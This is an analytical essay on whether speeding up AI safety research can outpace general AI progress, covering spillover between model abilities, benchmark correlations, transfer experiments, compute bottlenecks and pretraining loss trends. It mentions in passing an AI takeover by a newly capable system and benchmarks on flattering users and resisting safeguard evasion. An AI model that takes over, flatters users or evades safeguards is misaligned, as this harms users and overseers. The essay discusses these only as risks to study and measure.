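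Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They suppose that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe. If humanity has to pass through some dangerous levels to reach safe ones, moving faster reduces the time spent in danger. They also argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so growth can make the world safer sooner.

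But this result requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which one factor doesn't speed up. The yearly risk is A × x, where A is the level of technology and grows as (1 + t)^k. x represents safety policies that improve on a fixed schedule, so it shrinks as 1/(1 + t)^2 however fast technology advances. If k is 0.5, the risk over all future time adds up to 2, which leaves about a 14% chance of never having a catastrophe. If k is 1.5, the sum is infinite and that chance is zero. This is an extreme version of the argument from calendar-bound work.

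They also consider risk that comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, running it sooner neither helps nor hurts. An AI takeover at the moment a system first becomes capable of one looks more like this kind of risk. Faster progress would then help mostly by shortening people's exposure to other dangers.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the perspective of people alive today, many of whom will die of disease or old age if advanced AI comes late. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress until developers have the advanced system itself. They can then test it and use it to help with safety work, so progress should be very fast for weeks or months and still fast for about a year. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly,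 then pause before using the system widely.

If this is right, losing a month early on does less harm than the break-even condition implies. But this depends on the developer being able to pause when a pause is needed, and a rival close behind could make that impossible. Bostrom's conclusion also leaves out future generations, and someone who gives them a lot of weight would accept a longer delay to reduce the risk.

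Bostrom's warnings about pauses are also relevant to c. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to try again. Hardware may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Anyone who counts campaigning for a pause as calendar-bound work should allow for these outcomes when estimating its value.

### Can AI speed up calendar-bound work?

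Some work that seems to need a fixed amount of calendar time is just slow paperwork. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has credited AI with cutting months off the agency's licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The US Department of Transportation wants to use AI to go from an idea to a complete draft regulation in 30 days (Salon, 2026, *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI*). Writing and revising a complex rule can otherwise take months or years.

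If the new capability multiplies the speed of calendar-bound work by g, the condition becomes:

a > b + (b − g)c/r

In the example, setting g to 1.1 lowers the break-even point from 1.4 to 1.3. If g equals b, calendar-bound work keeps pace with general progress, and a only needs to exceed b. But only the help that the new capability adds counts towards g, because officials who already draft rules with existing AI would do so without it.

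Drafting is also only one part of making a rule. Ascher (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that a US agency must generally publish its proposal, take public comments and justify the final version in detail. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court, and judges may strike it down for factual or logical errors. If a rule takes 24 months and drafting takes eight of them, even instant drafting would leave 16 months, so g could not exceed 1.5. A careless draft could take longer overall than a careful one if it loses in court.

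Treaties may be even harder to speed up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even superintelligence might not dramatically speed up the negotiation of new treaties or institutions. Leaders' terms last years, and they need time to learn enough to make good decisions about AI. Some agreements also have to be made early. The United States and China might both promise now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because neither knows who will build it first. Once one of them has it, that country has much less reason to sign. The paper also says that getting AI's help a few months sooner could be enormously useful, which supports high values for both a and c.

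AI could even make some calendar-bound work harder. One critic of acceleration expects AI that is good at lobbying to help AI companies more than it helps people campaigning for a pause, because the companies have the most compute and the best models. For that campaign, g might be below 1.

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), faster progress could leave institutions even less prepared, or push governments into hasty rules that they can't enforce. But it could also get politicians to pay attention, and better forecasting might help institutions adapt.

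Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as other AI research. Companies could test AI separately on tasks from each field, run randomised trials that compare people with AI, and survey their staff about how much faster they work. Surveys are the easiest to run, but people can badly misjudge their own productivity. These measurements would show how much AI as a whole speeds up each kind of research. To estimate a and b for one new capability, we would also have to estimate how fast each kind of research would have gone without it. The ratio c/r is harder to estimate, because nobody has a common unit for comparing a month of diplomacy with a month of safety research.

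## Can one ability be improved without improving the others?

Whether a speedup for safety passes the break-even point depends on how much of it spreads to general AI research. It can spread because the model also gets better at other research, or because other developers learn the method and use it for something else. The case for acceleration holds only if both kinds of spillover are small.

### Two lists that look alike

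One critic of acceleration compares why today's AI systems are bad at AI research with why they are bad at alignment research. In AI research, the systems judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual questions, and become unreliable when a task has no known right answer. In alignment research, they can't reason well without a right answer to check against, and they are bad at philosophy. These weaknesses are so similar that fixing them in one field would probably fix many of them in the other.

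Suppose a training run has failed, and a researcher has eight possible explanations but can test only two. Choosing well takes much the same judgement as deciding which of eight objections to a safety plan is serious. Ordinary science involves many such choices, so an AI that is bad at conceptual work will probably be a mediocre scientist too. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* discusses the danger that AI will produce "slop", or work that looks convincing but is wrong. It similarly suggests that alignment researchers and general AI researchers share some interests in addressing this problem.

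The critic concedes that an AI that improved only at philosophy would probably help alignment research more than general AI research, because alignment seems to need more conceptual breakthroughs. But the critic doubts that anyone can improve only that ability. A model that learns to think well about philosophical puzzles may also get better at thinking about messy problems of every kind. Even if it didn't, another developer could use the same technique to train research judgement.

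The critic would reconsider if people gave examples of someone speeding up a narrow ability in a language model without using a general mechanism that would work elsewhere. This test is demanding because the method has to be narrow as well as the result, and almost any training method can be used on more than one subject.

A supporter could reply that the test is too strict, because AI companies learn little when someone applies a method they already know to a new subject. On this view, a collection of expert-rated philosophical arguments has little spillover of this kind, but a new way to train models on questions without answers could have a lot.

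### What benchmark scores have in common

Researchers have looked for overlap between abilities in the scores of existing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) meant to measure safety actually measure general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, including maths problems and medical exam questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varied most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation, so they treated it as each model's general ability.

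Next they ranked the models by general ability and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. On every benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of the results.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
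| Answering questions about a long text | 88.8% |
| Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Resisting human-written prompts meant to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks correlated with general ability at least as strongly as the ability benchmarks did with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

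The first four benchmarks mostly measure what a model knows or can work out. Resisting manipulation and not flattering the user depend more on how a model is inclined to behave. Safety-relevant capabilities such as conceptual reasoning belong in the first group, which is hard to distinguish from general ability. But Ren and colleagues warn that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks will correlate with general ability, so each one needs its own check.

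Later studies found the same overlap among abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark matched its rank on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as its rank on other reasoning benchmarks. They also tried to predict individual answers using either a single ability score for each model or separate scores for reasoning and knowledge. Using separate scores improved the predictions by only about 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

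The gap was largest, at about 0.06, between refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones. Models that were good at one tended to be bad at the other. This is again a difference in how models are inclined to behave.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis, which looks for hidden traits that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, one trait explained 75% of the variation in scores.

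Some of this agreement may come from how the tests are scored. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models similarly. In one analysis, a shared format mattered about twice as much as a shared subject.

Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found an apparent trade-off between recognising when an AI agent had behaved safely and refusing harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18.

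A more basic problem is that these correlations don't show that improving one skill would improve another. Older schoolchildren read better and run faster than younger ones, so the two skills are correlated across a school, but reading lessons don't make anybody run faster. Similarly, larger models trained on more text do better at nearly everything, so skills can be correlated across models even if they have no direct connection.

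*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the kind of score Ren and colleagues used is largely a proxy for model size. The figures Ren and colleagues reported fit this prediction. Training compute had a 91.6% correlation with a model's rank on the long-text questions, slightly higher than the correlation for general ability.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that two abilities can be improved separately either. They may look unrelated because companies have trained them to different degrees, even though a new training method would improve both. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis separates what benchmarks share from what is specific to each, but factor analysis can't show whether a developer could improve the specific part by itself.

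### Training on one skill and testing another

Researchers can test this by training a model on one skill and measuring what else changes. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver uses islanders' statements to work out which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. The model's score rose by 125% on a hard American maths competition and by 38% on an easier one.

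Critics of acceleration can cite this striking example, but the size of the effect varies a lot. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports that training another model on the same kind of puzzle raised its average score on seven maths benchmarks by less than 3%.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in several directions. They trained separate copies of a small model, each on 5,000 problems in maths, science, logic or mixed puzzles, then gave every copy all four tests. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained.

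| Training | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Every kind of training improved the model's maths, and logic training helped almost as much as maths training. But only logic training made the model good at logic, and only puzzle training helped much with puzzles. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of maths before the experiment, so practice in any kind of reasoning brought that ability out. It had probably seen few logic puzzles. If this explanation is right, a speedup spreads mainly to abilities a model already partly has.

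Whether gains in one ability spread to others also depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that had become good at maths and found that in most of them the gains had not spread to other subjects. They then trained one model on the same maths problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on four tests of other skills, including conversation and following instructions, from 45.7 to 53.2. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions lowered the average to 29.0 or 21.1, depending on the style of the solutions.

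A developer could try to keep a gain narrow by using imitation, but if this made the model bad at following instructions, it would be a poor safety researcher. In this experiment, the method that kept the model useful also produced gains that spread to other abilities.

Training only on safety topics may not keep the gains narrow either. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) reports that, in all 40 comparisons, practice problems that needed the same style of reasoning as the test helped more than problems on the same topic. The average advantage was 10.8 percentage points in one experiment and 14.3 in the other.

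If this holds outside maths, practice in arguing about AI control will help with any work that needs the same style of argument. But it also gives supporters some hope, because if safety research relies on long philosophical arguments and general AI research on quick guesses followed by experiments, a gain in one may do little for the other, even though both are about AI.

None of these experiments trained conceptual reasoning. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer by training a small model on 5,000 open-ended requests that had no reference answers. A second model that had learned human preferences scored the responses. This training raised the small model's score on a standard maths test from 71.6 to 79.2 and its score on a programming test from 58.5 to 82.3. Training directly on maths instead raised the scores to 79.8 and 82.9.

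Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. On one test of open-ended conversation, the model trained on open-ended requests won 61.2% of comparisons, while the model trained on maths won only 29.9%. Training on open-ended requests, by contrast, improved skills that AI researchers use every day almost as much as training on those skills directly.

Leading AI companies already train their models heavily on maths and programming, though, so further training may bring out less additional ability in those areas. Yin and colleagues also gave open-ended training to a model that had already trained on maths. Its maths score rose by another 3.4 points. One programming score rose by 1.9 points and another fell by 1.2, while its win rate in conversation rose from 29.9% to 48.8%. Open-ended training after maths training therefore helped mostly with open-ended work.

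This is encouraging for supporters, but maths and programming tests measure skills AI systems already have in abundance. The critic worries more that better conceptual reasoning will improve research judgement, which AI systems lack.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) provides some evidence about whether judgement transfers between fields. Researchers trained models to say how likely a hypothesis was, given the evidence, and tested them on a field left out of the training. The models' overall confidence was still sensible, but they hadn't learned which of the new field's hypotheses deserved more confidence. If safety judgement works the same way, training it won't make a model much better at choosing experiments in other areas of AI research.

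But that would also hurt safety research, which keeps raising questions unlike any that experts have rated. Supporters need the gains to spread from the training examples to new safety questions but not to AI research in general. Researchers could test this by training a model on rated safety arguments, then measuring how well it judges both unfamiliar safety plans and ordinary AI research proposals.

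### From a prompt to reasoning models

Spillover through the method is harder to test because it depends on what other people do later. The critic's main example is the phrase "let's think step by step". In 2022, researchers found that adding it to a prompt made language models much better at reasoning problems, because the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering. It was a simple form of elicitation that somebody could easily have used to improve a model's philosophy.

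Writing out the steps also gave developers something to train. They could use reinforcement learning to strengthen the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. This produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The same thing happened on a small scale in the logic experiment by Xie and colleagues. During training, the model's answers became about four times as long, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the puzzles contained no examples of this.

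The critic concludes that even harmless-looking elicitation can reveal a general mechanism, and that other developers may need only vague details to reproduce it. This is a fair warning, but one famous success doesn't show how often this happens. Most prompting tricks have not led to a new kind of model. Step-by-step prompting also helped with many kinds of reasoning from the beginning, so it never looked narrow. Researchers who find a new way to improve conceptual reasoning could check whether it also helps broadly by trying it on ordinary AI research tasks before they publish it.

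Cooper and colleagues' work on conceptual reasoning raises the same issue. Their expert ratings mostly cover specific arguments, so they may not help much with choosing machine-learning experiments. But an AI company could use the same grading method on research proposals. If the method works well and companies haven't already thought of it, the spillover could be much larger than any test of the original model would show.

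### Abilities that come apart

AI abilities can develop at different speeds, and systems are often very good at one thing and bad at something closely related. For example, leading AI agents write code very well, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes their poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck.

But this gap is between work that is easy to check and work that isn't, and both general AI research and safety research include plenty of work that is hard to check. If poor performance on open-ended research limits AI progress, the gap supports the critic, because an improvement made for safety research would also remove a bottleneck for general AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* does not settle whether fully automated AI research depends on solving this problem.

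Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can produce narrower gains. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), researchers taught 12 models to produce random outputs with the right frequencies, as a fair die would. The skill carried over to random distributions that the models hadn't practised and to other tasks that need varied answers, but some models got worse at arithmetic. The training therefore improved one ability without making the models better at everything. However, that ability is far simpler than judging a safety plan, and anyone can use the same training method for other purposes.

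Behaviour is easier to separate from general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how often AI agents choose to use dangerous capabilities. A model's safety on this test correlated only weakly with its general quality, at about 0.10. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that fine-tuning for safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. These results are encouraging for alignment research, but they don't show that researchers can improve safety-relevant reasoning without improving other abilities.

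Guessing is harder to classify because a model may rarely guess due to either an ability or a habit. To avoid guessing, it has to recognise that it doesn't know the answer and be willing to admit this. A model that declined every question would never guess, even if it knew nothing about its own limits. Similarly, if two models are equally good at judging how sure they are, but one answers whenever it is at least 20% sure and the other only when it is at least 80% sure, the first will guess much more often. Its developer could change this just by training it to be more cautious.

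A developer could therefore make a model guess less without improving its judgement. To measure judgement, a tester would have to ask the model how likely each answer was to be correct, then check whether it gave higher probabilities to its correct answers.

Ren and colleagues found a similar problem with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure also improves when a model gets more answers right. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone. So calibration may be fairly separate from accuracy, and a poor choice of measure can hide this.

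### Finding software flaws first

Sometimes the protective ability and the dangerous one are the same. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its programs or a criminal break into them. A developer can train the model to refuse criminals, but a request to check the user's own software looks much like a request to attack someone else's. Chan and colleagues say a key question for dual-use abilities like this is whether people can put defensive uses in place before harmful uses spread.

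One answer is to control who gets the model first. For example, a developer could give it to the makers of widely used software three months before anyone else, so that they can find and repair many of the flaws that attackers would have found with the same model. Security researchers already do something similar when they report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before publishing it.

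This works well when repairs are quick and last a long time. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and a hospital with old equipment may take months to do so. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The head start ends as soon as someone steals the model or another developer releases one that is just as good. The developer also has to choose which defenders to trust with the model, and including more of them leaves fewer people exposed but makes a leak more likely.

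Supporters of acceleration could use the same approach for conceptual reasoning by giving safety researchers a new model before anyone uses it for general AI research. In the 36-month example, a project that speeds up safety research by 50% and general progress by 30% lowers preparation from 72 units to about 69. Preparation returns to 72 if only safety researchers can use the new capability for the first 4.8 months and general progress meanwhile continues at its old speed. With a year of exclusive access, it rises to about 76.

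But separating the two groups is harder here than in computer security. Attackers and software makers are usually different people, while safety researchers and general AI researchers often work for the same company, and sometimes one person does both jobs. The staff who trained the model will also know how they did it. And a safety result may help general progress. For example, a better way to make a model follow complicated instructions could also make it a better assistant for AI research. The company would have to keep a valuable tool from its own researchers while its rivals tried to catch up.

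Early access would be easier to monitor for safety research, though. Only a few companies have the chips and staff to do the most advanced AI research, and inspectors could check how those companies use a model much more easily than they could watch attackers, who are numerous and hard to identify. Without inspectors, everyone else would have to trust a company's promise that only its safety researchers were using its best model.

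## Does scarce compute limit safety research or general research more?

Safety research and general AI research both need experiments as well as thinking, and smarter AI workers don't speed up the chips that experiments run on. A rise in AI labour, even one that nobody aimed at safety, therefore helps safety research more if general research relies more heavily on experiments, and leaves safety research behind if the reverse is true.

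### How fixed compute limits faster thinking

Suppose a project takes ten months. Researchers spend five of them thinking and writing code, and the other five waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half months, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast. If experiments took just two of the ten months, the same AI would make the project 3.6 times as fast, and the limit would be five times.

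In practice researchers can adapt. With more time to think, they can design better experiments, try ideas on smaller models or stop a failing run early. Economists allow for this with a formula called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of research, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is cognitive labour. K and L are both set to 1 today, which makes Y equal to 1 as well. The formula takes a kind of weighted average of compute and labour. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the field relies on compute. Starting from today's amounts, 1% more compute speeds up research by about α%. ρ determines how well plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Both ten-month projects have ρ = −1, with α = 0.5 for one and 0.2 for the other.

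If ρ is negative, speed has a ceiling. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term in the brackets. With K still at 1, speed approaches α^(1/ρ) but never exceeds it, however many or however clever the AI workers are. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. A negative ρ means an elasticity below 1. For example, a ρ of −0.4 gives an elasticity of about 0.71.

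With that value, if labour rises tenfold and compute stays fixed, L^ρ is about 0.40. In a compute-heavy field, where α is 0.5, the sum in the brackets is about 0.70, and research goes 2.4 times as fast, with a ceiling near 5.7. In a compute-light field, where α is 0.2, the sum is about 0.52, and research goes 5.2 times as fast, with a ceiling near 56. The table covers other values of ρ.

| ρ | Elasticity | Compute-heavy field: speed with ten times the labour | Compute-heavy field: ceiling | Compute-light field: speed with ten times the labour | Compute-light field: ceiling |
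|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 | 4.9 | 25 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 5.8 | 3,125 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 102 | 5.9 | about 46,000 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 1,024 | 6.0 | about 10 million |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | none | 6.3 | none |

In every row, the compute-light field speeds up about twice as much as the compute-heavy one. So if safety research is compute-light and general research is compute-heavy, cheap AI labour speeds up safety research more, even if nobody builds a special safety tool.

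But a better balance can still reduce total preparation, because calendar-bound work gets less time. Suppose general progress speeds up as much as general research does. In the 36-month example, with ρ at −0.4, the dangerous milestone arrives after less than 15 months, and total preparation rises from 72 units to about 91. If calendar-bound work added three units a month instead of one, total preparation would fall from 144 units to about 120. The speedup reduces total preparation when calendar-bound work adds more than about 1.9 times as much per month as safety research did before the speedup.

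A weaker bottleneck makes the trade worse. With ρ at 0, both fields go faster, but the milestone arrives even sooner, so the break-even ratio drops to about 1.5. Supporters of acceleration therefore have reason to hope that scarce compute holds general research back.

The calculation probably overstates the harm, because AI also improves through larger training runs, which have to wait for new chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If only that part goes 2.4 times as fast, general progress overall goes about 1.7 times as fast. The trade is then worthwhile as long as calendar-bound work adds no more than five times as much as safety research.

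### What AI companies' spending reveals

These results depend on numbers that researchers have barely begun to measure. The main attempt to measure them is Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which examines whether AI could set off runaway improvement without any new chips. They argue that if the elasticity is below 1, this could happen only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed human staff would eventually achieve runaway progress. They find that condition fairly implausible.

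They estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. During this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily use compute in place of people, they should have responded by buying much more compute per employee.

When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which is above 1 and so means that a fixed supply of compute does not put a ceiling on research output.

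But the largest models also grew enormously in those years, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which researchers need near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

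The two versions disagree because each calculation became cheaper, while training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If researchers need compute itself, this suggests that compute can replace people, since companies shifted their spending toward it as it became cheaper. But if researchers need near-frontier experiments, it suggests that companies can't do without them, since they spent a growing share on experiments even as the price rose.

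The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments that a company has the compute to run therefore never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs they are comparing. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

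*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for the same company and year, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to the final training of released models. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the error would shift every observation by the same proportion. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be off.

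The choice between the two versions matters a great deal for differential acceleration. With an elasticity of 2.58, ten times the labour makes a compute-heavy field 4.6 times as fast and a compute-light field 7.7 times as fast. The compute-light field still gains more, but general research accelerates so much that the trade is worthwhile only if calendar-bound work adds less than about 0.8 times as much protection as safety research.

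With an elasticity of zero, neither general research nor safety research that needs even a few near-frontier experiments would speed up at all. But safety work that consists purely of argument would get the whole tenfold speedup. This would be the best result for supporters of improving conceptual reasoning.

### Are the ceilings realistic?

Economists have much better data on other industries. Their estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI research to between 2 and 100 times today's speed. The research organisation Epoch AI has used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a runaway improvement in AI software would soon stop. At that elasticity, a compute-heavy field could reach at most about six times its current speed.

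Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the table's ceilings for a compute-heavy field, then argues against relying on them. Its main objection is that the formula describes a process that is only as fast as its scarcest input, but AI research may have several routes to the same goal, and only one has to work. Researchers might learn enough from small experiments, design much better ones, or improve the software around an existing model. When labour is abundant, they will move to whichever route needs the least compute.

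Another objection is about what the ceilings imply. If ρ is −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers joining an AI company today could never make its software improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Forethought finds any ceiling below 10 times the current pace implausible and any below 30 times somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It bases this judgement on thinking through what such researchers could do and talking to people in the field, not on measurement. Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

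Figures from manufacturing also omit the effects of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster, because they describe what happens when a factory hires more workers. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. Their median answer was six times. The manufacturing data also cover periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while a boom in AI labour could change it a thousandfold or more.

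Compute may be the wrong thing to hold fixed, because if better algorithms halve the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that companies will use the savings to build bigger models instead. Forethought answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

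This is good evidence against the extreme case in which extra labour is useless without extra experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because new staff may have made up for the missing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s.

Forethought's main objection creates a problem for supporters of acceleration, because general researchers might switch to methods that need little compute just when AI labour becomes plentiful. If that lowered their field's α to 0.2, the same as safety research in the example, both fields would go 5.2 times as fast. The milestone in the 36-month example would then arrive after seven months, and preparation would fall from 72 units to 43.

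Past improvements give some reason to doubt that the switch would be easy. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many of the algorithms that improved language models helped more when developers used more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. An AI worker who tested such an algorithm only on a small model might wrongly reject it.

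However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected far more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with little compute. If chips became scarce and AI workers plentiful, researchers might start looking for such algorithms and find them.

### Newer estimates

Research on this question grew quickly in 2026, but it hasn't produced a better measurement of the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how AI speeds up its own development. They cite Whitfill and Wu's study on how well labour can replace experimental compute and call its findings inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's nine contributors. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) lists shortages of data, training compute and experiments among what could stop an acceleration, but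 doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Tadepalli takes an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, from an existing economic model. This elasticity measures how well one research task can stand in for another, and therefore how well AI workers can make up for a shortage of human ones. The compute in Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run the AI workers, not the chips that run their experiments, so the model can't show whether experiments would be a bottleneck.

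The supply of AI labour may have limits of its own. Tadepalli finds that runaway improvement without new chips requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do more work per chip. In 80% of the simulations, the second was the weaker of the two. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each chip's output of AI work grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company running AI workers on a fixed number of chips would need two and a half years for the tenfold rise in the example.

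A company can get there sooner by giving AI workers more of its chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But chips that run AI workers can't run experiments at the same time, so this raises L partly by lowering K.

The most direct evidence may exist but isn't public. METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic and found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR reached this view or how much weight it gave to compute.

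Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways for companies to find out. The best would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but less so if the company varied the number of AI workers instead of human ones. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

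### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, seems at first to bear on the question. It gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Measured on OpenAI's own computer code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Once it fell to about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

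*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A faster fall could come from more researchers, more chips, better AI assistance or all three, and a list of losses and release dates can't separate their effects. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, an explanation that doesn't separate labour from compute either. It credits automation with a smaller part, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

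gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues more specifically in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw isn't certain of this, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. If gw is right, much of the acceleration was a one-off. The episode would also be an example of labour and compute complementing each other, because two years of ideas did little to lower the loss until OpenAI could use them in a large training run.

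However, thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who thinks that getting more out of each unit of compute has played a very large part in speeding up AI research. If researchers achieved that mainly through better ideas, labour was replacing compute. The article also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though thezvi doubts this.

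The loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI and likewise notes that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. To separate labour from compute, a company would also have to publish the compute used for each model's final training and for the experiments leading up to it, along with the amount of human and AI work.

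### Is safety research the lighter user of compute?

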